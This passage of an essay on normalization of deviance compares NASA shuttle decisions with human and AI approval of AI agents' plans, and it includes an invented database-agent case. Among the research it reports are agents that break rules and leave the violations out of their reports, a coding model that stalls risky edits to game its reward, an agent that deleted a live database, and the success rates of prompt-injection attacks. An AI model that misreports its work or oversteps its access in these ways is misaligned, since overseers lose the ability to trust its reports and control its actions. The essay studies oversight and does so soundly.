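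Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared in 1 to 30 per cent of trials with one in which they appeared in about half. Rare targets made people's criterion much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity hardly changed, so searchers could still see the targets but needed stronger evidence before reporting them. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because less precise studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The team also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the original papers did not report enough data.

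Levari's participants became more willing to report a rare thing, while these searchers became less willing, and feedback explains much of the difference. Levari's participants were not told whether they were right. In search experiments, the shift towards a strict criterion was considerably larger when people learned the result of each trial than when they got no feedback. Someone who keeps answering "nothing there" and keeps hearing "correct" learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, she may suspect that she is being too strict.

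Expertise reduces the effect of falling prevalence but does not remove it. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50 to 20 per cent during the task. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast cell, although the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion significantly. Professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year and those who examined fewer than 500 both shifted, but with nine people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference between them.

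The strictness also persisted after the conditions that produced it had changed. People who did the feedback round first, which ended with a long run of mostly normal cells, remained strict in the next round, where half of the cells were abnormal and they got no feedback. A reviewer who behaved the same way would keep using a threshold learned in safe times after the danger had risen.

Checking identity documents is even closer to approving something. In the experiments in *You shall not pass*, people compared faces to detect fake IDs. As mismatches became rarer, participants needed less evidence to accept that two faces matched, so they let more fakes through. They made more of these errors while feeling relatively confident, so the errors are harder to catch by asking reviewers how sure they are.

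Shuttle flight reviewers got feedback too. After approving a launch, they learned within days whether the shuttle had come home. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights, up to and including Columbia's last. That is just under 2 per cent, at the low end of the range used in most of the search studies. Each safe landing confirmed the decision to approve the launch, just as being told "correct" confirms a searcher's decision to report nothing.

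The feedback was also one-sided, unlike the laboratory feedback. Searchers who raise a false alarm find out about it, but a manager who stops a launch sees the delay and never learns whether the shuttle would have failed. If Thiokol's managers had held to their engineers' advice and NASA had waited for warm weather, Challenger would probably have flown safely, and some people might have remembered two days lost to an unproven worry. Stopping a launch therefore caused a visible delay with no visible benefit, which put pressure on managers to approve launches. The search experiments do not include this pressure.

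These experiments predict leniency when damage is common and when disaster is rare. Both were true of the shuttle, but nobody seems to have tested the two conditions together. A suitable experiment would show people many flawed items, almost all of them harmless, and reveal the outcome only for the ones they approved.

### From one reviewer to an organisation

Even if Gino and Bazerman's results had held up, they would have described a kind of inattention, which is closer to complacency than to normalization. The near-miss experiments match normalization better, because participants know that harm was narrowly avoided and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

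The experiments also lack most of what Vaughan considered important. Participants are usually strangers who work alone for about an hour, with nothing at stake beyond a few dollars or course credit. They have no launch schedule to meet, and nobody's chart becomes a precedent for later decisions. The experiments can therefore show that individuals have a tendency, but not that it survives a review in which other specialists look for flaws in the argument.

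Review is much better at correcting errors that differ from person to person than errors that everyone shares, and the search and near-miss results suggest that experts and novices are biased in the same direction. If so, NASA's reviewers might have drifted to some extent even without a tight budget, and Vaughan's culture of production would explain why nobody corrected the drift rather than why it began. She would probably object that the organisation came first, because it decided which anomalies reached people, what words they used for them, and whose doubts counted. The existing experiments cannot settle this, because none of them varied the organisation.

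An experiment to test Vaughan's account of precedent would have groups of engineers review a series of damage reports over several weeks and write a justification for each decision. Half of the groups would see the earlier approvals before deciding, and half would judge every report against the original standard only. At the end, every group would review the same severely damaged part. If precedent has the effect Vaughan describes, the groups that saw the earlier approvals should accept the part more often and cite those approvals as the reason. If both kinds of group accept it equally often, individual habits, such as feeling reassured because earlier damage did not lead to disaster, would be the better explanation.

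## How approval of AI-generated plans could drift

A company that approves AI-generated plans could drift as NASA did, with a written reason for each step. The company described here is invented, so it illustrates how this could happen but is not evidence that it does.

### An invented example

The company runs an online booking service for medical clinics. It uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision, to maintain its database of patients and appointments. The agent writes a plan for each change, and an engineer approves or rejects it. In a 2023 OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether users should approve an agent's action only if it comes with a fallback procedure. The invented company has such a rule, which requires every plan to include a tested way to restore the data.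 The agent must make the change on a copy of the database, undo it, and check that the copy matches the original. This test takes about 40 minutes.

In January the agent proposes deleting a column that once held discount codes. The server for test copies is down until Monday, and the company has promised clinics a new version on Friday, so the agent marks the plan "no tested restore". The reviewing engineer finds the column empty and approves the plan, noting there is nothing to restore. She is right, and the change causes no trouble. But schedule pressure has already affected her decision, because in a quiet week she would have waited for the server.

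The agent saves a summary for later use: "Column deletion approved without tested restore. No problems." The summary leaves out the reason for the approval, that the column was empty. In February the agent proposes deleting a column that does hold data, though no program seems to use it, and cites the January approval. Another engineer takes the note as a precedent and approves the new plan because a similar one turned out well.

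The exceptions grow over the spring, from unused columns to records that clinics rely on every day. In March an untested plan wipes the reminder settings of 300 patients. Engineers rebuild the settings from a log within an hour and bring back the test for that one table. The next 60 untested plans run without error, so the engineers conclude that the table was the problem. Vaughan calls this kind of evidence, a failure followed by successes, a mixed signal.

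In June a faulty change goes unnoticed for six days over a holiday. The company keeps nightly backups for seven days, so the engineers recover the data with a day to spare. They blame the holiday and don't expect anything similar to happen again, which makes this a weak signal. By August the signal has become routine, because a third of all plans include the words "no tested restore" and engineers now take them as a sign that a change is simple.

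In September the engineering manager sends the directors a one-line summary: "500 expedited changes, 330 hours saved, no data lost." Every figure is accurate, since the engineers recovered the data both times it was nearly lost. But the directors do not learn about those incidents, or that "expedited" means untested.

In October the company rewrites the rule to match its practice. Plans now need a tested restore "unless rated low risk", and the agent assigns the rating. An auditor who compared the plans with the rule would find nothing wrong. The company also puts the agent in charge of its other products' databases, and the number of untested plans reaches 2,000 a month.

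In November the agent proposes merging duplicate patient records, matching them by surname and telephone number. It has merged duplicate supplier records before without trouble, so it rates the plan low risk, and an engineer approves it. The plan merges parents with their children. The booking pages still load normally, and the clinics take nine days to work out why patients' details are wrong. By then the last good backup has been gone for two days. Nobody can undo the merge, because the plan kept no record of which appointments belonged to whom, and the original test would have failed for that reason.

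### What 500 safe plans were worth

If 500 plans have caused no harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, by the same method that gave the upper bounds for the shuttle. At 2,000 untested plans a month, that rate would mean 12 harmful plans a month on average.

Even a much lower true rate could cause trouble at that volume. If one untested plan in 1,000 did lasting harm, the company would have had a 61 per cent chance of seeing no such harm in the first 500 plans, but would have only a 14 per cent chance of seeing none in a month of 2,000.

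The summary also counted the March and June plans as successes, although they were near misses and the most informative of the 500 plans. Two faulty plans in 500 is a rate of 0.4 per cent, which at the new volume would be about eight a month. Engineers would have to notice each one before the backups ran out.

### Where the shuttle comparison is weak

Software can keep every plan, exception and reason in one place, whereas the O-ring history was scattered across NASA's files. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms have converged on designs in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. In the invented company, anyone who looked up the January decision would have seen that it covered an empty column.

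But somebody has to look it up and compare the new plan with the original rule. Vaughan wrote that everyone at NASA knew the histories of the O-rings and the foam, and that what mattered was how they defined the risk. Senior managers had heard less than she suggests, but her account fits the booster engineers, who knew the history and found it reassuring.

An AI reviewer with the complete record might do the same. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models borderline refund and claim requests along with three very similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions on those cases from denial to approval raised the models' approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points. The February mistake closely resembles a finding in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian,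 Wang and colleagues, 2026), where one correct exception made small models more likely to allow a similar item that was still forbidden.

The record also needs to come from the software that ran the plan, not the agent's own account. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces where finishing the task meant breaking a rule. Most agents that broke the rule had written it down first, and their final reports often did not disclose the violation.

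The ability to rehearse is a larger advantage. No ground test could reproduce a shuttle launch, but an engineer can run a database change on a copy as often as she likes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, says that a coding environment is much easier to simulate accurately than a robot's surroundings, and that the hard part is simulating the user. Testing the merge on a copy of the patient database would have shown that nobody could undo it, but not that clinics would take nine days to notice it.

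A copy may also leave out the services around the database. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the hosting provider's system then also wiped the backups. A rehearsal on a separate copy would probably have missed the backup deletion. Reports of the incident mention no approval step, so it is an example of the harm a tested restore should prevent, not of normalization.

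Rehearsal therefore makes drift easier to avoid, but does not make it unlikely. The invented company's rule required rehearsals, and each exception removed one. Everyone could see that skipping a rehearsal saved 40 minutes.

The comparison with the Shuttle does not apply at all when a faulty plan looks like a good one. Inspectors could measure a burned O-ring, but an engineer who reads a tidy plan to merge records may not realise that it will confuse parents with children. If she approves it, her mistake is inattention or automation complacency, not normalization of deviance. The invented case does involve normalization, because the rule made each missing test visible and engineers gave reasons for accepting it.

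Many companies have no such rule, so a rise in approvals is hard to interpret. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic showing that new users let an agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users may have normalized a known flaw, stopped paying attention, or learned correctly which tasks the agent does well.

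Popular accounts tend to merge these explanations. Johann Rehberger, in an essay quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), argues that companies lower their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Vaughan's idea covers lowering a standard after review, but not skipping the review.

### What could make drift worse

**Volume and speed.** NASA launched 24 shuttles in the five years before Challenger. The invented company runs about 100 untested plans every working day, and an engineer who spent five minutes on each would need more than eight hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before any failure. Precedents also pile up faster, so a drift that took NASA years could take weeks.

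One benefit of volume is that a company can learn from 2,000 plans much faster than NASA could from 24 flights. A month without harm would reduce the upper bound from 0.6 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. But the company would have to run all 2,000 plans to get that evidence.

**New versions.** A run of safe plans is evidence about the model that wrote them. Cursor can release a new model version as often as every five hours, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an update may be worse "in unexpected ways", so they test each one before release. Suppose the booking company had changed its agent's model after the 400th untested plan. The new model would have only 100 safe plans of its own, which is consistent with a harm rate of up to about 3 per cent, or 60 harmful plans a month.

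The older model's record would still be some evidence about the newer one if the two were similar, but the company would need to find out how similar they were. Barkett and colleagues argue that each new generation of AI systems needs its own safety evidence, and that earlier releases are precedent rather than proof. New engineers also inherit the record. In Vaughan's account, newcomers may adopt an accepted practice without question, or object at first and then go along once they learn the reasoning behind it.

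Shavit and colleagues warned that AI systems built from similar data and methods may fail in the same way at the same time. The 0.6 per cent upper bound assumes 500 independent trials. If the agent had written 25 kinds of plan and used each one 20 times, with every plan of a kind succeeding or failing together, the record would amount to only 25 trials, and the upper bound would be about 11 per cent of the kinds. The agent could also run the same faulty merge on every clinic's records in one night, whereas each shuttle flight put one vehicle at risk.

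Rehberger mainly worries that someone will hide instructions in text that an agent reads. Cold weather coincided with the shuttle's weak seals by chance, but an attacker can look for the kind of plan that reviewers no longer check, so a record without incidents may mean only that nobody has tried an attack.

AI-generated plans can change in response to what reviewers accept, unlike the Shuttle's O-rings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible cycle in which a tired reviewer approves plans quickly, the developer counts those approvals as successes, and further training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without the agent intending it, because training reinforces whatever gets approved.

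Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk they have not observed, but Cursor has reported a related problem. Jackson and colleagues trained their model, Composer, partly on users' responses to its edits. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. The flaw in this reward, which was based on people's reactions, led to too few edits rather than bad edits that passed review.

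Memory can have a similar effect without any training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store "successful" runs and later apply them too broadly, as the booking agent did with its January note. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues gave seven leading models 40 cases with invented histories of past actions and feedback. In one example, a customer service agent had learned that refunds earned good ratings, and offered refunds that nobody had requested. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose what had scored well before, against the interests of users or the business. Without the histories, they took no unsafe actions. Because the histories were invented, the experiment shows that a misleading record can change an agent's behaviour, but not how often real records are misleading.

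At the booking company, each plan that passed review would leave a note for the agent to copy. After enough rounds, the agent's plans would be more likely to pass review, whether or not they were safer.

### Telling drift from justified learning

Dropping a safeguard can be the right decision. Suppose the booking company's engineers had picked 300 untested plans at random and run the restore test on each afterwards. If every restore had worked, at most about 1 per cent of such plans would have lacked a working restore, and the engineers would have had a good argument for relaxing the rule for that kind of plan.

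The 500 safe plans did not show this. A plan with no working restore usually does no harm, because a restore is needed only when a change goes wrong. The company was counting plans that had not needed a restore, much as NASA counted flights on which no large piece of foam had come off.

Several observations would help to separate learning from drift:

| What to check | Justified learning | Drift |
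|---|---|---|
| Written reason for an exception | Explains why this plan cannot lose data | Cites an earlier approval |
| Scope of the exceptions | Stays within the kinds of plan that engineers have tested | Spreads to larger changes and more important data |
| Response to a near miss | Engineers look for the same fault in other plans | Engineers treat it as a special case and continue |
| Change of model | Engineers gather new evidence | The old count carries over |
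| Restore tests on a random sample of exempt plans | The restores work | Some restores fail |
| Review by someone who has seen only the original rule | Agrees with most approvals | Rejects many of them |

No single row is conclusive. After the near miss in March, the engineers restored the test for one table but did not check the others, so the fix is weak evidence that they learned from it. A new reviewer may reject many plans only because the original rule was too strict. The random sample is the most reliable check, because it tests the plans themselves rather than anyone's opinion of them.

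Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching the reviewers as well. Their warning signs include shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate, falling disagreement with the agent, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs could mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that the plans have improved. Planting known errors helps to distinguish the two, because attentive reviewers should catch them however good the other plans are. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change their behavior to do well on the measures.

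Planted errors are better at detecting complacency than normalization. By August, an engineer at the booking company who was given a planted plan without a restore test would have noticed the missing test and approved the plan anyway. To detect normalization, someone would have to ask her what result would make her stop allowing the exception. In January, she could easily have answered that she would stop if a column turned out to contain data. By October, two near misses had changed so little that it is hard to think of a result, short of losing patients' records, that would have made her stop.

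## What studies of people and models approving AI work have found

The booking company is invented, but researchers have studied real people doing the same job, and most of those people approved plans and commands they should have stopped. The reason is less clear. Their standards may have moved, as Vaughan described, or they may not have looked closely. Nearly all the studies so far measure how closely people look.

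### Reviewing a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, some could correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

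Three of the six plans were flawed. In the currency task, for example, the plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped one. A tutorial had explained this limit to the participants beforehand.

The trust figures in the table cover the 127 people who could not edit the plans. The last two columns show how often the task was completed correctly without human help and when people could change both the plan and the actions.

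| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, these participants trusted the flawed plans as often as the good ones, 87 per cent of the time, so their trust did not indicate which plans were flawed. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were plausible because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what each task required.

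The measure used by He and colleagues is a little unfair to the participants because it counts trusting any plan below the top quality score as a mistake, even though the flawed credit card plan gave the right result 78 per cent of the time. The currency plan is a cleaner test because it never worked unless somebody changed it, and 84 per cent of people trusted it.

When people could edit the plan but not the actions, correct results rose from 0 to 10 per cent on the currency task but fell from 95 to 75 per cent on the alarm task, where the original plan had been fine. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

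Correcting the assistant's actions as it took them was more useful for the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that broke the instructions. People who could step in at that point got the right result 23 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could not. Approving a good plan does not prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

Participants earned about £8 an hour, plus five pence for each good plan or correct result, and no real money or appointments were at stake. Someone paying their own credit card bill would probably read more carefully. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2026. A newer one would write fewer flawed plans, but reviewers might not get better at catching the remaining flaws, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

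Each participant judged only six plans in one session, so the experiment could not have detected a change in their standards over months. But participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the results were correct, with a correlation of about −0.2. Experience may have made them too trusting, or trusting people may use assistants more.

### Fifty prompts later

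Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command in a study with 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the research vendor running the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

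Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. Testers stopped it about 17 per cent of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct measurement of how approval gets worse over many decisions, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. About 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early in a session. Either they had learned before the study that such prompts are usually harmless, or they did not care much what happened in an environment that was not theirs.

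The decline also comes from comparing different people, because each tester met only one dangerous command. If testers who got through 50 prompts were quicker to approve from the start, that would explain some of the decline. Anthropic published the study when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. But 143 out of 1,053 is a simple count, and it would still be a poor result after correcting for a modest bias.

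The study measured inattention rather than a change in what testers would accept. The dangerous command was unlike the ordinary prompts before it, so testers had not already accepted a milder version as a precedent. Anthropic did not report asking the testers who approved the command whether they had noticed the danger, so it is unclear from the results whether those testers read the command and decided it was tolerable or never read it.

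### What Claude Code users approve

Outside the laboratory, Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

NASA's reviewers were judging something more like a plan than a single command. A developer reviews a plan once for a whole piece of work, but may have to approve or reject dozens or hundreds of commands a day. The 39 per cent also contrasts with the study by He and colleagues, in which participants accepted almost everything. Claude Code's users are working on their own projects and know what they want.

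But users also reject plans because they solve the wrong problem or because the users have thought of something to add, so a high rejection rate does not mean that users catch dangerous plans. To learn whether users reject the right plans, Anthropic would have to compare the number of serious flaws in rejected and approved plans.

*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an earlier Anthropic finding that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. If Anthropic calculated this rate and the later one in the same way, the share of prompts that users refuse has fallen from 7 to 3 per cent. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed.

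Users can also stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer) run without approval. Anthropic reported that 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as permission to run any Python program. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

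These rules are the closest thing in the field data to normalization of deviance. Like NASA's experience base, a rule changes the standard for every later case of the same kind, whereas a single approval applies to one command. The record includes no written reason, though. It also isn't clear that users ever held the original standard, because Anthropic chose the default. A developer who never thought every command needed approval hasn't lowered their standard by dropping that default.

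### Drift or earned trust

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that new users fully auto-approved about 20 per cent of their sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The study's text, in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes this as "a steady accumulation of trust", but part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves once they know the product.

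The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time of the study, so the most experienced group consists of very heavy users. People who had a bad experience early may have quit, in which case the comparison would overstate how much any one person's trust had grown.

But the same study found that experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new users did, in roughly 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent, Blockchain News reports. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for longer but stepped in more often when something looked unusual. The favourable reading is that they have stopped approving every step because watching the work and intervening is a better use of their attention.

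On the unfavourable reading, they interrupt more because they no longer stop bad actions in advance. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly rewriting a file that the user can restore. It would have done little to prevent the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds.

Blockchain News argues that trust drove the change, since the time Claude worked alone rose smoothly and did not jump when Anthropic released better models. The smooth rise is weak evidence for telling justified learning from drift, because both would be gradual.

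Approval rates alone can't show how carefully users review actions either. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A careful user might refuse those ten and another 20 that she doesn't want, and so approve 97 per cent. A careless user who refuses 30 actions at random also approves 97 per cent, but will usually let through at least nine of the ten harmful ones. To tell the two users apart, a researcher has to know which actions were harmful.

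In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those that used the automated check.

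These figures show that approval prompts do not reliably prevent harm, but not that people had grown careless. People may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for important changes to live systems. The figures also cover only flagged sessions and are not broken down by how experienced the users were.

If users' trust is earned, the share of harmful actions they approve or don't interrupt in time should stay level or fall as they gain experience. If they are drifting, it should rise, especially in the kinds of work where they have relaxed their rules.

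A rise in approvals would still not show whether users had stopped looking or had changed their minds about what was acceptable. To find out, a researcher could show the same users an identical set of commands every few months, away from their normal work, and include some known to cause damage. The users would explain what each command does and say whether they would allow it. Those who describe the danger correctly but become more willing to allow the command have changed their standard. Failing to spot the danger is a different problem.

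### What practitioners report

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, has talked about normalization of deviance since at least 2017. In an interview with the technology news site The Register, quoted by The Next Web, he said that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will at first do "a good job", then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

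Brandwine compared this to an emergency room nurse who answers every alarm on the first day, becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually fails to answer a real one. This sequence agrees with the decline that Anthropic measured, but it is mostly about attention. The nurse has not examined a failing heartbeat and judged it acceptable. Brandwine's account would be closer to Vaughan's if the hospital had reviewed the false alarms and formally decided that staff could answer them later.

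The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM have also moved away from having a person approve every step. Their agreement adds only limited support, because all of these companies sell AI products and frequent approvals make agents slower and less attractive to customers. IBM's objection also differs from Brandwine's. IBM warned that human approval can become "liability laundering", in which the person who approved a step takes the blame for a system others designed.

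Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that one outage blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI help, although Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools directly. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon responded by requiring extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

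This may be consistent with Brandwine's objection, which is to asking one person for a long series of approvals. A senior engineer who reviews a few important changes faces a different task. But if most changes at Amazon become AI-assisted, the senior engineers will face a long series too. Reviewing the code would not have been enough in this incident, because the bad advice had already passed through a human engineer.

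Johann Rehberger's argument, which Willison quoted in December 2025, is more about the companies that build AI products than the people who click "approve". Companies let language models take consequential actions even though an attacker can hide instructions in the text the models read, and he argues that these companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

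One weakness in the comparison between NASA and AI developers is that AI has few settled standards to drift from. Rehberger's case avoids this problem because it involves a rule from computer security. Long before language models, programmers learned not to let text from an untrusted source trigger an important action without a check. A company that drops that check for an AI agent has departed from an established rule. To show normalization in Vaughan's sense, though, Rehberger would also need a record of the company recognising the risk and giving reasons to accept it. He offers a practitioner's observation of the industry, which can show where to look for such records but cannot replace them.

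His objection also suggests that better evidence would come from attacks somebody has actually tried. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, in which hidden text was meant to make an agent do something harmful. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models that used the automated check, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check.

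If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4 per cent. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not really independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4 per cent. The testers had also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who worked on the current ones might do better. Even so, 720 failed attacks are much better evidence of security than a year without incidents.

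### AI systems as reviewers

Using an AI reviewer removes boredom as a cause of bad approvals. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The check blocked 89 per cent of the commands and did just as well late in a session as early on.

The human testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so a company that used both would have blocked about 90 per cent instead of 89. Anthropic's figures do not include how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands in that test. This matters because people have a reason to switch off a check that gets in the way too often.

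Spotting an obviously dangerous command is much easier than judging whether a whole plan is a good idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the harder skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals written by an Anthropic model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

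The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. With only 92 comparisons, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent in about 95 per cent of attempts. The best result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, especially since it is the highest of many models' scores. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

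Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals would have answered the same question, as when a reviewer chooses between two plans for one job. Eighteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but Baig and colleagues also found signs that models comparing such pairs gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question. A reviewer with that habit would be likely to approve a plan that answers the request neatly but has a serious flaw elsewhere.

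*TASTE* does not measure drift, because the models judged each pair of proposals without a history of earlier decisions. It also treats the researchers' opinion as the right answer, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. It is still relevant because a reviewer that cannot tell a good plan from a bad one cannot be relied on to uphold a standard, even if the standard stays the same.

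Adding AI reviewers does not necessarily help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams and found that teams often behaved less safely. It traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check for safety failures in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore problems that appeared, explain them away or treat them as somebody else's job. Having agents criticise each other's work or discuss it in a group chat did not reliably make teams behave as safely as a single agent.

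That list mixes two different failures. An agent that never checks is inattentive, but one that finds a problem and explains it away has taken something like the first step in Vaughan's sequence. The third item on the list resembles the situation of Keith Coates at Marshall, who worried about the cold but had no formal responsibility for the launch. Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams with single agents, not early decisions with later ones, so their results do not show whether a team that explains away one problem will explain away a larger one next time.

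The gap may not disappear as models become more capable. Srinivasan and colleagues saw no clear trend, and one of the strongest models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic studied AI organisations that had to weigh business goals against ethics. It found much smaller gaps for Claude Opus 4.5, which it had specifically tested for safety as an agent, than for Claude Opus 4.1. Specific safety work may therefore matter more than general ability, though this evidence comes from only one model.

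Only the precedent experiments come close to testing whether AI reviewers' standards change. In the study by Yao, Yang and colleagues, models became far more willing to approve a borderline request when the record showed approvals of similar ones. The models had the relevant facts each time, so inattention doesn't explain the result. But the researchers wrote the past decisions themselves, so the study leaves open whether a model reviewing hundreds of plans would create a lenient precedent as well as follow one. Testing that would mean letting a model's own approvals build up as its record, with no human corrections, and then giving it a plan it had rejected at the start.

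## Ways to stop the drift and the evidence for them

The evidence for remedies is weaker than the evidence for drift. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from accident investigators, who look for safeguards that were missing before a disaster. But organisations that never have an accident may lack the same safeguards.

### Limits that survival cannot raise

NASA's reviewers let the worst damage the shuttle had survived become the new limit. One remedy is to write down, before a flight, how much damage would stop the next one and why. Then only a new analysis can raise the limit, not a safe landing.

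Thiokol had a written limit for O-ring erosion from 1984, but it did not stop the drift. When flight 51-B came back with a burn nearly twice as deep as the supposed maximum, the people who had set the limit decided what exceeding it meant, and they blamed a badly sealed ring. The required response to exceeding a limit therefore needs to be in writing too, for example that nothing launches until someone outside the project has accepted the explanation. The system must also usually be able to meet the limit. NASA's rule against debris allowed no foam loss, but shuttles lost foam so often that people stopped treating the rule as a limit. The main drawback of setting limits early is that engineers choose the numbers when they know least, so some will be too strict and delay safe work.

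Waivers could also expire. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical items, and that more than 36 per cent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. If a waiver lapsed after two years, the programme would have to fix the part or justify the exception again before people forgot it was an exception. But renewing 3,233 waivers every two years would mean six or seven renewals every working day, and reviewers would probably sign without reading. Renewal also achieves little unless it requires new evidence. The launch constraint on the O-rings came up before every flight, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row.

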